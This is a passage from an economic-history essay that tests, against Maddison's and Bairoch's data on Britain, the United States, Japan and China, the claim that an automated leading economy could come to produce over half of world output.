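China's reforms began at the end of 1978, but Maddison's table has no entry between 1973 and 2001. Starting in 1973 includes a few slower years, which probably makes the gap too small. The last row is rough because the IMF and Maddison compare prices differently. Maddison estimates that China grew 6.7% a year from 1973 to 2001. If it instead grew about 10% a year for three decades, in line with official figures, and the rest of the world grew 3% a year, the gap was 6.6 log points a year.

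Japan's 4.3 log points a year is the largest gap for any single country between two dates in Maddison's table. A country that started with 25% of world output and matched that gap would reach 50% in 25 years, and one that matched China's official growth would do so in 17. The gap of 16 log points a year used in earlier examples is more than twice even the higher, official figure for China. There is no historical example of a large economy outgrowing the others that fast.

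Japan and China were also followers that grew quickly by adopting machines and methods richer countries had already developed, which an automated leader could not do. Britain and the United States are closer parallels because they spent much of their rise at the technological frontier. Their gaps were smaller. The fastest period for either was 1820 to 1870 in the United States, at 3.3 log points a year, but population growth accounted for almost three quarters of that.

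### Davidson's extrapolation from Britain

In the Forethought essay, Davidson uses Britain's rise to argue that the United States could plausibly pass half of world output. American output is now about one third of the rest of the world's, a ratio of 1:3. Multiplying that by eight gives 8:3, or 73% of the world total. China's ratio of 1:4 becomes 8:4, or 67%. The White House's January 2026 paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* also discusses whether AI could separate leading countries from the rest as industrialisation did.

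Davidson is right to multiply the ratio, because multiplying a 25% share by eight would give an impossible 200%. Britain's share grew eightfold and its ratio 8.6-fold, but using 8.6 would add only about a percentage point to his results. It matters more that Britain's rise is measured at PPP, while the American 25% is at market exchange rates. At PPP the United States has 14.6%, and an eightfold rise in its ratio would bring it to 58%. China's share at PPP is about 20%, so his 67% for China doesn't change, and China rather than the United States would end up with the larger share.

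The choice of dates matters even more. Davidson places the eightfold rise in the Industrial Revolution, but his figures start in 1500, more than two centuries earlier. From 1700 to 1870, Britain's ratio grew only 3.3-fold, partly because its population grew faster than the rest of the world's. Its output per head grew 1.9-fold relative to everyone else's. The next table applies each multiple to the present starting shares.

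| Multiple taken from Britain | United States, from 25% | United States, from 14.6% (PPP) | China, from 20% (PPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (share of GDP, 1500–1900) | 73% | 58% | 67% |
| 3.3 (output ratio, 1700–1870) | 53% | 36% | 45% |
| 1.9 (output per head only, 1700–1870) | 39% | 24% | 32% |

With the multiple from the Industrial Revolution, only the United States at market exchange rates reaches a majority of world output, and it barely does. Whether to leave out population depends on whether robots and AI systems multiply the way Britain's workers did. If they do, the second row is the fairer comparison.

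Manufacturing gives Davidson more support. The ratio of Britain's manufacturing output to the rest of the world's grew 15-fold between 1750 and 1880. An equal rise would take the United States from 17% of world manufacturing to 76%, and China from 28% to 86%. Other countries also lost industry as Britain gained it. In Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, which reproduces Bairoch's estimates of manufacturing per head, China falls from 8 in 1750 to 3 in 1900 and India from 7 to 1, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. If an automated leader's cheap goods closed factories abroad in the same way, followers would lose output instead of gaining it through spillovers. But Britain ruled India for much of that time, and historians dispute how much of India's decline was due to colonial policy rather than cheap cloth, whereas Davidson's argument is about a country that outgrows others without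 coercing them.

The analogy also holds only if a large country can repeat what a small one did. Britain, with under 3% of the world's people, could make 23% of the world's manufactures because foreigners bought so many of them. A country with 73% of world output would have few customers of comparable size, so it would need to use most of its output itself. An automated economy might do this by reinvesting in its own machines. History offers little guidance, because no country that started near the present American share has come close to an eightfold rise in its output relative to the rest of the world's, or even to the 110 log points needed to go from 25% of world output to half. The United States gained 48 log points from 1913 to 1950, starting from 19%. China may have gained 53 between 1700 and 1820, starting from 22%, but the evidence for those years is weak.

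Finally, an eightfold rise, or 208 log points, takes time to accumulate. Britain did it through a small growth advantage that lasted for centuries. If automation added 16 log points a year to the leader's growth, followers would have to lag by 13 years for the leader to gain that much. If the leader's output doubled every year while the rest of the world grew at 3%, a lag of a little over three years would be enough. Followers took decades to adopt British technology, but the lag suggested earlier for China and the rich countries is one to three years. At 16 log points a year, a three-year lag would multiply the leader's ratio by only 1.6. Britain's example therefore supports Davidson's figures only if automation raises growth much more than Korinek and Suh expect, or if copying becomes far slower than it has been in recent decades.

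### How the leads shrank

Britain's lead shrank first in manufacturing. In Bairoch's estimates, Britain's manufacturing output per head in 1880 was 2.3 times that of the United States and 3.5 times that of Germany. By 1913 the United States was ahead, and Britain's lead over Germany was down to 35%. British manufacturing per head grew by about a third over the same period, so Britain lost its lead because others industrialised. According to Broadberry, the United States and Germany overtook Britain in income largely because their workers later moved out of farming.

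Britain's share of world GDP fell more slowly at first, and for a different reason. The ratio of a country's output to the rest of the world's equals its population ratio multiplied by its output-per-head ratio, so the two effects add up when measured in log points. The table applies this to Maddison's figures. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Country and period | Total change in output ratio (log points) | From population | From output per head |
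|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1500–1870 | +216 | +103 | +113 |
| Britain, 1870–2001 | −109 | −95 | −14 |
| United States, 1870–1950 | +135 | +68 | +68 |
| United States, 1950–1973 | −28 | −12 | −17 |
| United States, 1973–2001 | −4 | −16 | +12 |
| China, 1973–2001 | +106 | −10 | +117 |

Population growth elsewhere accounts for almost nine tenths of Britain's relative decline. British output per head was 3.9 times the average for the rest of the world in 1870 and still 3.4 times in 2001. Southern Ireland's departure from the United Kingdom in 1922 explains a small part of the population effect. Within the rest of the world, Germany's output per head rose from 58% of Britain's in 1870 and matched it by 1973, while many poor countries fell further behind and their populations grew quickly. The Globalist's *Global Balance Sheet* similarly attributes western Europe's fall from about a third of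 world GDP in 1913 to a fifth in 1998 largely to its slow population growth.

An automated leader would be less exposed to this. If machines do the work, a rival gains little output from having more people, and the outcome depends on how fast each side adds machines. Without the effect of population, Britain might have avoided the main cause of its decline, but its rise and America's would each have been only about half as large.

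The American peak in 1950 owed something to the damage that two world wars did to other economies. Output per head in western Europe grew by 0.8% a year from 1913 to 1950, compared with 1.3% in the previous four decades. American growth also slowed, but by less. If western Europe and Japan had kept up their earlier growth in output per head, the United States would have had 25.6% of world GDP in 1950 instead of 27.3%. So by slowing growth in those economies, the wars and the Depression between them raised the American peak by roughly two percentage points. The United States already had 19% of world GDP in 1913, so most of its lead predated the wars.

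After 1950 that advantage faded. VoxEU's *Rebasing 'Maddison'* finds that the income gap between western Europe and the group of countries dominated by the United States was largest in 1950. The Economics Observatory cites work by Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills showing that much of Europe's post-war growth was a return to the trend that the wars had interrupted. Japan grew beyond its old trend, and by 1973 its output per head was six times its 1950 level. Its share of world GDP had risen by 4.8 percentage points, almost as much as the American share fell. Western Europe's share stayed at about 26%, because the rest of the world was also growing quickly.

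Poorer countries were catching up in industry at the same time. Bénétrix and co-authors found that manufacturing per head tended to grow faster in less industrialised countries between 1920 and 1990, most strongly from 1950 to 1973. Many of these countries protected their new industries from imports in those years, so a country does not always need open trade to catch up.

From 1973 to 2001 the United States' share of world output barely fell any further. Its output per head grew faster than the average elsewhere, which nearly offset its shrinking share of world population. So a leader that lost part of its lead to catch-up in one period could keep the rest for decades.

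China's lead in growth has shrunk, although its share of world output at PPP has not yet fallen. The lead was 3.8 log points a year in Maddison's figures for 1973 to 2001, and it is 1.7 in 2026 and will be 0.7 in 2027 if the IMF's forecasts are right. Higher output per head produced all of China's gain in share up to 2001 and also made up for its falling share of world population. That source of growth weakens as a country runs out of existing technology to adopt.

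### Whether any country has held half

In Maddison's estimates, no country has ever produced half of world GDP. The highest share is 32.9%, which he gives for India in the year 1 and for China in 1820. The American share peaked at 27.3%, and Britain and India together produced only 21% in 1870. The American share is larger at market exchange rates, about 40% in World Bank data for 1960.

China made about a third of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and 1800, when most goods were made by hand. Britain's share never passed 23% in the years for which Macmillan gives figures. The United States came closest to a majority, with about 45% in 1953 by Bairoch's estimate. It may have briefly passed half around 1945, but many German and Japanese factories were idle then, so that peak is weak evidence of how large a share a country can reach through its own growth.

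Groups of countries have held majorities of world manufacturing or GDP. Europe made 53% of the world's manufactures in 1860 and 62% in 1900. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together produced 57% of world GDP in 1950, but their share had fallen to 45% by 2001. A majority was therefore not enough to keep this bloc pulling ahead. The case does not test Davidson's argument under the conditions he sets, because the bloc's members traded with everyone else and sold them technology, and their extra output did not give them extra workers. It does show that a bloc can lose a majority while its members grow richer and remain on good terms.

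These comparisons are more reliable from 1820 onwards. Maddison wrote that his figures for earlier years involve more conjecture. In *A. Maddison*, a Connections review of one of his later books, the economic historian Gregory Clark calls those figures "fictions". Jutta Bolt, who works on the Maddison Project, tested several ways of projecting GDP back in time and found that Maddison's, based on 1990 prices, still gave the most plausible results.

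An error in the early figures would barely change the growth gap but could make the extrapolation badly wrong. Suppose Britain's true share in 1500 was twice Maddison's estimate. Its average growth gap up to 1870 would fall from 0.58 to 0.39 log points a year, both tiny. But its output ratio would have grown about fourfold instead of more than eightfold. Davidson's method would then give the United States 59% of world output, or 42% if its starting share is measured at PPP.
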